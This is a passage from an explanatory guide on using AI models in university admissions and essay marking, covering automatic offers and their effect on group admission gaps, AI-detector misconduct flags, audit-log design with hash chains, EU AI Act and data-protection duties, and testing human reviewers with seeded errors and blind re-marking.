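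The switch also changed who got into which university. According to the UK's university admissions service, UCAS (2020), around 15,000 students whose first-choice university had rejected them now met the conditions of its offer. Of these, 90% had chosen a university with high entry requirements. UCAS's *What happened to the COVID cohort?* reports that between the switch and the end of the admissions cycle, the number of UK 18-year-olds with a place rose by 5.5% overall and by 7.5% at these more selective universities. The overall rise in the same period of 2019 was 1.6%.

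This was possible because the government lifted its caps on student numbers, including in medicine. Even so, UCAS estimates that about 1,000 more students than expected had to wait a year or chose to do so. Not every university benefited from the extra demand. *The 2020 cycle* (Barr Miller and O'Kelly, 2020) reports that the number of students with places over the whole year grew by 12% at the most selective universities and hardly at all elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Ucas data* reports that eight English institutions lost at least a tenth of their UK acceptances. Other changes in demand during the pandemic probably contributed to this.

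The favourable-or-neutral rule would have stopped the model from lowering anyone's grade. But some schools graded more optimistically than others, so students with strict teachers would still have lost out to students with generous ones. People couldn't easily have done the downgrading instead. The model lowered about 281,000 A-level grades, so ten minutes on each would have taken around 47,000 hours, and there were no exam scripts to read. It would have been more realistic to use the model to find schools whose grades were far above their past results, and have people question those schools before results day.

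"Favourable only" is a poor rule for marks. Letting a model raise marks but not lower them protects students from its harsh errors, but the marks slowly lose their meaning. It seems better to let software correct only arithmetic and leave every change of judgement to a person, whether it raises or lowers the mark.

### When places are scarce

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for 2,000 places at a university. Software automatically admits 1,200 who meet a published standard, and staff fill the other 800 places from the remaining applicants. For simplicity, each of those applicants has the same chance of a place.

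| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Admitted automatically | 1,080 (13.5%) | 120 (6%) |
| Left for staff | 6,920 | 1,880 |
| Admitted by staff | 629 | 171 |
| Admitted in total | 1,709 (21.4%) | 291 (14.6%) |

Applicants in group A were much more likely to get in, and the whole gap came from the automatic step. The software rejected no one, and staff treated both groups equally.

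Let $a$ be the share of a group that the software admits and $q$ the chance of everyone who is left. Then

$$\text{admission rate} = a + (1-a)q$$

$$\text{gap} = (a_A - a_B)(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is 800/8,800, or one in eleven. If staff treat both groups equally, the original gap of 7.5 percentage points therefore shrinks by only an eleventh, to 6.8 points. To bring both groups to 20%, staff would have to admit about 15% of the remaining applicants in group B and 7.5% of those in group A.

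Automatic offers also affected the applicants who didn't get one. Assuming all 10,000 started with an equal chance of a place, that chance fell from 20% to 9% for the rest once the software had filled 1,200 places. In a competition, an offer to one applicant is adverse to the others, so it can't count as harmless under the rule.

If staff would have chosen the same 1,200 people, however, the software only saved time. A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the standard is unfair, because group A may be better prepared for the course. But the university has to be able to defend the standard. If the standard requires an advanced mathematics course that few of group B's schools offer, the software is mostly selecting applicants by which school they attended.

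The choice of standard can therefore matter more than the choice between software and staff. Since 1998, Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class. Every school has a top tenth, so this spreads the guarantee across schools more evenly than a single test score would. Studies of the effect on enrolment have had mixed results, according to Duffy. One found that the guarantee made high-achieving students more likely to apply to a university that matched their ability, by 24 percentage points for those from low-income families and 15 for wealthier students. A popular university can't keep a fixed promise if the number of people who qualify keeps growing, and the University of Texas at Austin now guarantees places only to the top 6%.

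### Steps that only look neutral

*Queue order* can decide who gets in. Suppose a university has 8,000 files and makes up to 1,500 offers as it reads them. If it makes an offer to one in four applicants, it runs out of offers after 6,000 files, and the last 2,000 applicants have no chance. If a model ranked the files, it effectively rejected those applicants, although nobody decided to reject them. Order matters much less if the university reads every file before making any offers, although readers may still be more tired by the end.

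Delay can harm applicants even when everyone gets a decision. An applicant who hears three weeks later than others may miss a deadline for housing or a scholarship, or accept another university's offer because she can't wait. The harm is greater for people who need a visa or can't afford to pay two deposits.

A *low-priority label* moves the file further back in the queue and shows the reader how the model rated the applicant. A softer name, such as "standard processing", changes little if readers learn what it means. Hiding the label keeps the rating from the reader, but the file is still delayed unless the queue order also changes.

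Sending essays for another reading can also push marks in one direction. Suppose a model's marks are far from the examiner's on 200 essays, with the examiner more generous on 100 and harsher on the other 100. If the system sends only the generously marked essays to a second examiner, some marks will go down and none of the harsh ones will go up. An exam board may want to do this to prevent grade inflation, but it should then treat the step as adverse.

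### Flags that start a misconduct case

Software may flag an essay as probably written by AI, or flag possible cheating during an online exam. The flag is not a penalty, but if it automatically opens a case, the student is worse off even if a panel later clears her. She gets a formal accusation, may have to wait for her result and has to prove that she did her own work.

A small error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 essays break the rules on AI use, and that detection software flags 80% of these and 1% of the others. That gives 400 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so nearly one in five flagged students is innocent. If only 100 essays break the rules, software with the same error rates flags 80 of them and 99 of the others, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent.

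The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but that it had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The dismissals don't measure the error rate of the university's AI detector, which it stopped using in March 2025, because staff can also raise suspicions themselves. One nursing student waited about six months for the university to clear her. During that time she was applying for jobs, and her transcript showed that the university was withholding results. Her wait shows why the rule should treat opening a case as an adverse step.

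A person with authority over misconduct should therefore look at the essay and other evidence, such as drafts, before the university contacts the student. A detector's percentage shouldn't be enough to open a case, because it gives the student nothing specific to answer, unlike a nonexistent source or a passage copied from another essay. Until someone decides that there is a case, the system should not change her marks or restrict her access to results.

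Exam-monitoring software could save the clip that caused a flag and let an invigilator watch it. If the student looked away because someone had entered the room, the invigilator could see that in seconds and close the matter without telling the student that she was a suspect.

### Repairs

A university with scarce places can cap automatic offers. If the software in the example admits only 400 people, in the same proportions as before, it admits 360 from group A and 40 from group B. Staff then have 1,600 places for the remaining 9,600 applicants. The final admission rate is 20.4% for group A and 18.3% for group B, so the gap falls from 6.8 percentage points to 2.1.

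A university can also *reserve places for human review*. Reserving 1,600 of 2,000 places differs from capping automatic offers at 400, because some applicants decline. A university that expects half to accept may send 800 automatic offers for the 400 unreserved places. If 600 accept, the extra 200 take places that staff had meant to fill. A reserve prevents this only if the university commits to it in places rather than offers, and accepts that it may have to admit more students than planned.

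Both repairs reduce the benefit of automation. With 1,200 automatic offers, staff still have to consider 88% of the applicants, and with 400 they have to consider 96%. A selective university rejects far more applicants than it admits, so a rule that lets software make only offers can't save it much reading. The rule is much better suited to colleges that admit most of their applicants.

Staff should *audit the people whom the software didn't select*, since these people may not know that they missed out. For example, staff could check a random 200 of the 8,800 applicants who got no automatic offer. If 16 of them met the published standard, perhaps because the software misread their transcripts, the software probably missed about 700 of the 8,800. The university can then correct the fault before it fills the remaining places. Only about 43 of the 200 would come from group B, so the university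 should sample enough people from each group to see whether the software misses one group more often.

The same staff could receive some of the automatically approved files, unlabelled and mixed in with the others. This would reveal wrong approvals, and staff could no longer assume that the software had declined to approve every file they received.

Finally, the university should *put a time limit on waiting*. If no one has opened a file after 15 working days, for example, it should go to the front of the queue, whatever the model's ranking. The system must not reject the applicant or close the file at that point, because that would turn a shortage of staff into an automatic refusal. The university also has to hold back enough places for these late files, or the applicants will have no chance of admission even once their files are read.

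## What the audit log must record

The system must record which applicants the software passed over and which files nobody has opened, so that the university can find and check them. The university also needs the log to handle complaints, because when a student asks in November why her essay got 13 out of 20 in May, the marker has probably forgotten.

The log entries from which someone can reconstruct one student's decision make up its *decision record*. From this record alone, a person who had nothing to do with the case should be able to find out:

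- what the model saw
- what it proposed
- what the reviewer saw, and when
- who decided, and why
- what the institution told the student

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented hospital where a model drafts the notes after each appointment and doctors accept or edit them. Months later, the hospital notices that many of these patients got late follow-up on abnormal test results. To investigate, it needs to know which version of the model and prompt was running on each date, who approved its wider use, and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. In many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails. A department that marks essays from AI drafts could easily have the same problem.

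### Which events to log

Ojewale and colleagues propose that all entries share a few fields, including an ID, the time, who or what acted, the type of event, and the model involved. Their design tracks a model through its development and use, so reconstructing a decision about one student also requires a case number in each entry about her.

Several entries in the table below contain a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. If the hash of the stored essay matches the one in the log, the essay is the one the student submitted.

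| Event | What to record |
|---|---|
| Submission | Time; hash of each file; number of pages |
| Model run | Versions of the model, prompt and rubric; settings; the exact text or images the model received; anything it could not read |
| Draft | The full output, unedited; results of automatic checks, such as a quotation that isn't in the essay |
| Judgement before the draft | Scores; the reviewer's name; time |
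| Opening the work and the draft | A separate time for each; which pages appeared on screen |
| Edit | Old and new values; who changed them; time |
| Decision | Result; name and role of the decision-maker; reasons |
| Notice | The exact message; time; where the system sent it |
| Appeal or correction | The student's grounds; who reviewed them; the new result and reasons |
| Automatic favourable step | The rule and its version; the data that met it; the action |
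| Case not selected | The rule and its version; the data that didn't meet it; where the file went next |
| Change to a threshold or rule | Old and new versions; who approved the change and why; start time |

Cases that the software doesn't select are easy to leave out of the log because the software takes no action on them. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on AI logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur. If software checks 10,000 applicants and makes 1,200 automatic offers, it should therefore also write an entry for each of the other 8,800.

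Changes to thresholds matter because they apply to many students at once. Suppose a college lowers the grade average required for an automatic offer from 3.5 to 3.3 on 12 February. An applicant with a 3.4 gets no automatic offer if the software checked her on 10 February, but would have got one two days later. If the log records the change and the applicants who were not selected, staff can find everyone in her position and run the check again. Ojewale and colleagues record approvals and exceptions to the usual controls as separate entries, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. Exceptions can also have an end date.

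A system can also use its log to enforce rules. One suggestion is to require an approval entry in a high-risk system's log before any entry that completes its deployment. An admissions system could similarly block a rejection until the log contains a decision by someone with authority over that case, so that the rule that only people reject applicants doesn't depend on everyone remembering it.

### A decision record

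The following invented record concerns a geography essay worth 20 points. The system hides the model's draft until the marker has entered her own scores.

| Time | Event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May, 16:52 | Submission | Essay, 5 pages, hash 7c1e… |
| 8 May, 17:03 | Model run | Model version of 2 March; prompt 12; rubric 3; temperature 0; new session. Page 5 unreadable |
| 8 May, 17:04 | Draft | Argument 5, evidence 3, structure 3. Total 11. "The rainfall claim has no support. The 2019 survey is out of date." |
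| 14 May, 10:02 | Work opened | Dr Ana Reyes, pages 1–5 |
| 14 May, 10:13 | Judgement before the draft | Argument 5, evidence 6, structure 3. Total 14 |
| 14 May, 10:13 | Draft opened | Dr Reyes |
| 14 May, 10:15 | Work reopened | Dr Reyes, page 5 |
| 14 May, 10:17 | Edit | Evidence changed from 6 to 5 |
| 14 May, 10:18 | Decision | Dr Reyes, course leader. Total 13. "The table on page 5 supports the rainfall claim. But the survey is out of date, so 5 for evidence." |
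| 2 June, 09:00 | Notice | Mark, comments, statement that the university used AI, appeal deadline of 30 June. Sent to the student's university account |
| 10 June, 14:20 | Appeal | "The 2019 survey is the most recent one." |
| 17 June, 11:35 | Correction | Prof. Jonas Lind, appeals examiner. Evidence 6, total 14. "The student is right about the survey." |
| 17 June, 11:40 | Notice | New mark and reasons. Sent to the student's university account |

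Dr Reyes entered a score of 14 at 10:13, then lowered it to 13 after reading a false remark in the model's draft. Without the earlier score, the log would show only that the model proposed 11 and she chose 13, which would look like independent marking. Because the system also kept the draft, Professor Lind can see where the mistake came from and look for the same remark in the drafts for other students who cited the survey.

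The log records the correction as a new entry and keeps the 13. If the system had overwritten the 13, nobody could later tell that the student had a lower mark for 15 days, which might matter if a scholarship committee met during that time.

### Why the exact draft matters

The audit log must record the AI's original draft as well as the model version and prompt, because running the model again when a student appeals may produce a different draft. Corsi and colleagues found such differences when they had models mark the same assignments repeatedly.

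This can happen even at a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. One cause is rounding: computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the calculations. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change.

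The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time the student appeals. Even rerunning an identical model couldn't show which draft Dr Reyes read. A rerun that gave the essay 12 and didn't mention the survey would be useful evidence that the original draft was unreliable, but it wouldn't explain why she took off a point.

The institution should store the exact text or images that the model received, as well as the student's original file. Software often converts a scanned file into text before the model receives it, and a later update to that software may make a page readable that was unreadable at the time of the assessment.

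Storage costs are a weak reason to leave this out. If the text for one application is 50 kilobytes, 60,000 applications need about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Scans take more space, but the institution has to keep those anyway. Privacy is a bigger concern, since the log then holds a great deal of personal information.

### Revealing later changes

After a complaint, someone may alter the log, for example to make it look as if the reviewer had opened the essay earlier. An *append-only* log reduces this risk because the software can add entries but not change or delete them. However, an administrator with full access to the server may still be able to do so.

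A *hash chain* makes such changes visible. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote as a demonstration, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed word, "GENESIS". The software uses a standard function called SHA-256, which gives codes of 64 characters. With invented codes of four characters, three entries from Dr Reyes's case might look like this:

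| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| Draft: 11 | GENESIS | a41f |
| Judgement before the draft: 14 | a41f | 93c0 |
| Decision: 13 | 93c0 | e7b2 |

Suppose someone changes the 14 to 13 to hide the draft's influence. When an auditor recalculates the second hash, the result is no longer 93c0. If the person also replaces that hash, the third entry's hash stops matching, because it depends on 93c0.

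But someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash to produce a valid chain. They can also delete the newest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. To make such changes detectable, the institution can send the latest hash every night to someone outside its control. An outside body that has received e7b2 can then detect a rewritten log that ends in a different hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services for this, and digital signatures to show who wrote an entry.

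Hash chains also make it harder to delete personal data when the law requires it, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. An institution can avoid this by storing the essay, draft and reasons separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete the content without breaking the chain. Short content needs extra protection. A mark from 0 to 20 has only 21 possible values, so anyone could hash each one and compare the results with the stored hash. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and deleting that number together with the content, prevents this.

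None of this shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If Dr Reyes types a 14 without reading the essay, the chain still preserves that 14.

### The legal minimum in the EU

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and let the provider and the deployer monitor how the system works (European Commission, *Article 12*).

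The purposes Article 12 gives for logging all concern the system rather than the student. The Act sets out minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. An essay-marking system could therefore comply without recording who decided any of the marks. For traceability, CEN's draft standard likewise calls for logs that show how the system was functioning, in enough detail for a provider or authority to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose.

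The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. A university that claims its decisions aren't solely automated will struggle to prove this unless its log records who made each decision, when they made it, and some sign that they considered the case.

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists their duty to keep logs. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a company hosts the marking system, the university may control little more than the final scores, so its contract should give it a copy of each complete decision record, including after the contract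 ends.

The reasons Dr Reyes typed may not count as an automatically generated log, especially if the university keeps them in its ordinary student database. Deleting them for that reason would be unwise, since they are probably the part of the record a student most wants to see.

### How long to keep the record

A six-month retention period can be too short for admissions. Suppose a model drafts an assessment of an application on 3 November and the university rejects the applicant on 28 March. If the university deletes each log entry after exactly six months, it deletes the draft on 3 May, only five weeks after the decision.

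Appeals can take much longer. In England and Wales, a student who has finished a university's internal appeals process normally has 12 months to complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for higher education. If she gets her mark in June 2028 and the internal process ends that November, she can complain until November 2029, 17 months after the mark.

CEN's draft would also require longer log retention for systems that could cause irreversible harm, lasting until it is possible to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. A wrong rejection could well be irreversible, because by the time anyone discovers it, other students have taken the places and the course has begun.

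A reasonable rule is to keep the decision record for at least six months, and until the last possible appeal or complaint is over. After that, the institution should delete it unless it has a specific reason to keep it. For long-term monitoring, it can keep statistics that don't identify anyone.

### Logging standards are still drafts

Two standards would give providers more detail than the AI Act does. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 is the European one that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard contains the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act.

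Neither standard was finished in June 2026. The international one had just reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comments. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, still listed both as under development in July. DIN, the German standards body, also describes the international standard as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*.

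CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European standard, about six months before the duties for high-risk education systems begin. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for it, had already adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work on the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission will check whether the standard reflects the law. Providers who follow the standard can be presumed to comply only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. Schools and universities that buy systems in 2027 may therefore have no finished standard to refer to.

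The drafts are still useful as a guide. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, the international draft requires logs to cover ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Entries include times and, where privacy permits, user IDs. But the draft doesn't impose a fixed schema, so an institution has to decide for itself to record, for example, that the reviewer judged the essay before she saw the AI's draft.

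The introduction to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European edition of that draft, says that developers often can't know what is important to log until a system is running. During a trial, an institution could find out what its log is missing by asking someone to explain ten decisions from their records, without talking to the reviewer, and noting what that person has to guess.

### What students can see

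In 2009, Peter Nowak failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and unsuccessfully challenged the result. He then asked the accountancy body for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but not his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. Ireland's data-protection commissioner agreed, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice (C-434/16).

In December 2017, the European Court of Justice decided that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. According to Mondaq's *ECJ examination answers are personal data*, the answers qualify because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and way of thinking, and their use can affect the candidate's rights and interests. The comments are also information about the candidate, since they express the examiner's opinion of the candidate's performance.

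The Court's reasoning seems to apply to AI-drafted assessments, although the Court did not consider AI. A remark that "the rainfall claim has no support" is about the student's work whether an examiner or a model wrote it, and probably even if the reviewer rejected it. Institutions should therefore expect students in the EU to be able to see the drafts, including rejected ones.

Students can't use this right to improve their answers afterwards. *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2018), a law journal's note on the case, points out that the scope of the right depends on why someone collected the data. An exam script records what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is still an accurate record. But a candidate could ask for a correction if the exam body mixed up two scripts or lost pages. The judges added that candidates may be able to have their answers and the examiner's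 comments deleted once nobody can challenge the result. This fits the rule of keeping records until the appeal period ends.

UK data-protection law is more restrictive. It exempts the answers that candidates write in an exam from the right of access, but not the examiners' comments. An exam body can delay its response to a request for the comments until after results day.

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive federal education funding. Students can inspect their education records within 45 days of asking, and parents have this right while the child is under 18 and not yet in college. These records include information that the institution maintains and that directly relates to the student. Private notes that a teacher keeps as a memory aid and shows to nobody else are exempt, but a draft in a shared marking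 system is unlikely to qualify. Students can request the correction of inaccurate records, though FERPA doesn't let them contest the judgement behind a grade. A student can have a logged mark of 13 corrected if the marker decided on 15, but she has to use the university's appeals process if she just thinks her essay deserved a 15.

FERPA doesn't generally protect applicants who never attend the institution. A student who enrols may therefore be able to see what a model wrote about her application, but an applicant rejected on the basis of a similar draft can't. FERPA also sets no general rule for how long institutions must keep records, but they can't destroy a record while a request to inspect it is pending.

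Logging less would leave an institution with less to disclose under these rights, but also with less evidence when it needs to defend a decision. It's better to write prompts that produce drafts the institution would be willing to show the student.

### Collecting no more than necessary

The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. A useful test for each log field is whether it helps to answer one of the questions at the start of this section. The time a reviewer opened the essay passes this test, but her location and mouse movements don't.

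Application essays often describe illnesses or family problems, and a poorly designed system could copy this information into the model's input, the draft, the reasons and several backups. It's safer to store each document once, with strict access controls, and refer to it by its hash elsewhere in the log. Information on ethnicity or disability that the institution needs for fairness checks should be stored separately, where reviewers can't see it. Ojewale and colleagues also suggest recording who inspects or exports the log, which would discourage staff from looking up a neighbour's child out of curiosity.

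### Monitoring the people who review

A log that records when Dr Reyes opens and closes every essay also records when she starts work, how fast she reads and how long her breaks are. She has good reason to worry about how her managers will use it. If they reward speed, she will read less. If they question anyone who spends less than five minutes on an essay, she can leave each one open while she does something else, and the times become useless as evidence.

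The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, if the workers will be "subject to" it. It's unclear whether markers are subject to a system that assesses students' work rather than their own. The answer is clearer if the institution uses AI to analyse the marking log and evaluate its markers, because the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. The log would then feed a second high-risk system that has staff as its subjects.

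The AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

An institution should agree with its staff in advance what the log is for. It could replace staff names with codes for routine analysis and look up a name only when it investigates a particular decision. It shouldn't use the recorded times to set pay or rank staff. It could still reasonably talk to a reviewer who confirmed 200 drafts without opening any of the essays, but they should also discuss how many cases she had that day.

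Students don't always have a right to know which employees handled their data. In a case about a Finnish bank (C-579/21), the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a customer can find out when and why staff consulted his data. He can learn who they were only if he needs their names to exercise his rights and the disclosure respects the employees' rights. A university could therefore withhold the names of technicians and clerks. Withholding the decision-maker's name is harder to justify, because a named person is supposed to answer for the decision.

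### A click is not a thought

The log shows that Dr Reyes had the essay open for 11 minutes before she entered her scores, but not that she read it. Her reasons for the scores are better evidence. They mention a table on page 5 that isn't in the AI's draft assessment, so she must have looked at that page. A reason such as "I agree with the assessment" wouldn't show whether she had read the essay.

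A log is better evidence that someone did not review a case than that they did. If a reviewer confirms a score 15 seconds after first opening a 650-word essay, she almost certainly hasn't read all of it. If she takes five minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

Even short review times can mislead. Software sometimes loads the next essay in advance, so the log should record when the essay appeared on screen rather than when the computer fetched the file. A teacher who prints her students' essays and marks them on paper may also seem to have spent only 20 seconds on each, because she opened the files just to enter her scores. Someone should ask her how she works before accusing her of rushing.

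## Testing the human check and correcting wrong decisions

The log makes it easy to calculate the *override rate*, the share of drafts that reviewers change. A university might present a rate of 4% as proof that its staff really check the drafts, but the same rate can come from good or bad review. Suppose two exam offices each review 10,000 drafted assessments:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
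| Wrong drafts | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers correct | 300 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct drafts that reviewers make wrong | 95 (1%) | 90 (1%) |
| Overrides | 395 (4.0%) | 390 (3.9%) |
| Wrong results after review | 295 (3.0%) | 790 (7.9%) |

Office B has a worse model and less careful reviewers, and it issues more than twice as many wrong results. Its override rate is almost the same because its reviewers catch a smaller share of a larger number of errors. A rate close to zero is just as hard to interpret, since the model could be excellent or the reviewers could be approving everything.

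As before, let $e$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that reviewers correct and $f$ the share of correct drafts that they make wrong. The override rate is then

$$o = ec + (1-e)f$$

The log records only $o$, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Williamson recommends monitoring how well people and AI work in combination. To do this, an institution needs tests in which it knows, or can find out, the correct mark.

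### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a draft with a known mistake, placed among ordinary cases to see whether reviewers notice it. English exam boards already include scripts with agreed marks in their examiners' work, so only the incorrect draft would be new.

To prepare a test, senior markers agree on marks for some old scripts, and someone attaches drafts containing mistakes to them. The mistakes should resemble those the model made during validation. If the model tends to give weak essays too many points, a draft that gives an excellent essay zero is a poor test because almost anyone would notice the mistake. The test should include both harsh and generous mistakes, since the Greek teachers responded differently to each.

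Seeded errors should be rare. If 5% of 5,000 ordinary drafts are already wrong, adding 50 seeded errors raises the share to only about 6%. If a quarter of the drafts were wrong, reviewers would soon notice and probably check more carefully than usual. Where reviewers score the work before they see the draft, the test should count how often they move from a correct first score towards the draft's wrong score.

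If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of $c$ is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. This range is a 95% *Wilson interval*. For a share $p$ found in $n$ cases, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \qquad \text{with } z = 1.96$$

A handful of seeded errors can't show whether a reviewer is careful. If she catches three out of five, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from 23% to 88%. With 120 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to 53–67%.

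The uncertainty about $c$ carries over to the results students get. Reviewers leave a share $e - ec$ of all drafts wrong and make a share $o - ec$ wrong themselves, so the final error rate is

$$e + o - 2ec$$

For Office A, the formula gives a final error rate of 3% if reviewers catch 60% of errors. If $c$ is only known to lie between 46% and 72%, the rate could be from under 2% to over 4%. The formula also assumes that reviewers either fix a mistake completely or leave it, and that seeded mistakes are as easy to notice as real ones.

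Seeding test cases means deceiving staff, even if briefly. The institution should tell them in advance that test cases will appear throughout the year, without saying which ones. It should agree with them on how it will use the results, and count test cases as part of their workload. Reviewers could see their own results privately, while managers see only the group's results. A low catch rate may result from a schedule that gives every reviewer only a minute per essay.

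Some staff may object that secret tests damage trust, but without them, failures in the check would come to light only through wrong decisions about real students. Announcing the tests may make reviewers more careful, which is welcome as long as the tests continue all year. Tests held only in one announced week would measure only how reviewers work that week.

Wrong drafts should never go on the work of students who are waiting for a result. Old scripts without names, or essays that staff have written for the test, are safer. Each test case needs its own number with no link to a student's record, and the software that issues results should accept only numbers from a list of real students. Staff must remove the test cases before anyone calculates averages, sets grade boundaries, ranks applicants or retrains the model. Otherwise an invented applicant could take a real applicant's place. Before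 releasing the results, someone should check that the number of results equals the number of students.

### Re-marking without the draft

Blind re-marking tests the system on real cases. The institution draws a random sample of finished work, and another marker scores it without seeing the AI draft or the final mark. The sample must include work on which the reviewer accepted the draft, because that's where the errors the reviewer missed are.

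Competent markers often disagree, so a final mark that differs from a blind mark isn't necessarily wrong. Having two people blind-mark each script shows how often markers disagree with each other. Suppose the final mark is more than two points from a blind mark on 12% of scripts. If the two blind marks are that far apart on 11%, the system is about as reliable as ordinary marking. If they are that far apart on only 5%, the system is adding errors.

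The same sample can reveal anchoring. If the final marks differ from the draft marks by 0.6 points on average, while the blind marks differ by 2.1, the drafts have probably pulled the reviewers' marks towards them.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 6 of 200 final marks are wrong, the true rate could be between 1.4% and 6.4%, and if 16 are wrong, between 5.0% and 12.6%. These ranges overlap, so 200 scripts may not be enough to tell Office A from Office B. With 400 scripts and the same error rates, the ranges no longer overlap. Two people who each spend ten minutes on each of 400 scripts need about 133 hours in total. An exam board can spare that time more easily than a small department can. A small department could combine samples from several terms, as long as the model and the procedure stay the same.

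It's best to re-mark before the results come out. Staff can then correct any wrong marks they find without a student having to appeal.

### Patterns in overrides and reading times

An institution learns more from overrides when it counts raised and lowered marks separately. If blind re-marking shows that the AI drafts are too harsh as often as they are too generous, but reviewers lower 300 marks and raise only 100, they are correcting the errors that favour students and missing many that hurt them.

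Offices should also compare override rates across groups of students, but equal rates don't prove equal treatment. If offices A and B were two groups in one office, such as native speakers and second-language writers, reviewers would change 4% of the drafts in each group, but almost 8% of one group's results would be wrong, compared with 3% of the other's. The blind sample therefore needs enough scripts from each group to compare their error rates.

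Comparing reading time with the length of the work can help show whether reviewers are reading it. At 240 words a minute, a 900-word essay takes 150 seconds longer to read than a 300-word one. If reviewers typically spend 95 seconds on the shorter essay and 105 on the longer one, they would have to be reading the extra 600 words at 3,600 words a minute, so they are probably reading the AI drafts and only glancing at the essays. The comparison works better for a whole team than for one person, who may print the essays and read them on paper.

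### When to stop using the system

An institution should decide in advance which findings will stop the system. Once results are due in a week, there will always be a reason to carry on. These limits are suggestions:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Software rejected, failed or marked down a student without a person's decision | Stop at once, even after a single case |
| A test case affected a real result | Stop releasing results until staff have found and corrected the effects |
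| Reviewers catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | Mark without drafts until a new arrangement passes the test |
| Final marks are less reliable than ordinary human marks | Mark without drafts |
| One group's results are wrong much more often than others' | Stop for all students and re-mark the affected group |
| The model or prompt changed without a new test | Stop until someone has tested it |
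| The share of zeros or other extreme marks jumps | Hold the batch and have people read a sample that day |

A small test may not settle whether the system has passed. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate could still be below half. The institution should then run a larger test, and if the system is new, it's reasonable to keep marking without AI drafts in the meantime. The institution claims that the human check works, so it should have to show that it does.

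Stopping also has to be practical. Marking 5,000 essays by hand at ten minutes each takes more than 800 hours. If nobody is available to do this, the institution will be under strong pressure to ignore its own rule, or students will get their results late. Someone who isn't responsible for the system's success should have the power to stop it.

### Notice, explanation and review

No test catches every error, so students also need a way to challenge a result. They can't do this properly unless they know a model was involved. From December 2027, the AI Act will require institutions to tell them.

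The notice "We may use AI in assessment" is too vague to be much use. A better one would read: "A language model proposed marks for your essay. Dr Reyes marked the essay before seeing those marks, and she decided your result. You have until 30 June to ask for a new marking." Students should also hear about the model before they submit their work, while they can still ask questions or object.

Article 86(1) of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an institution takes a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the decision.

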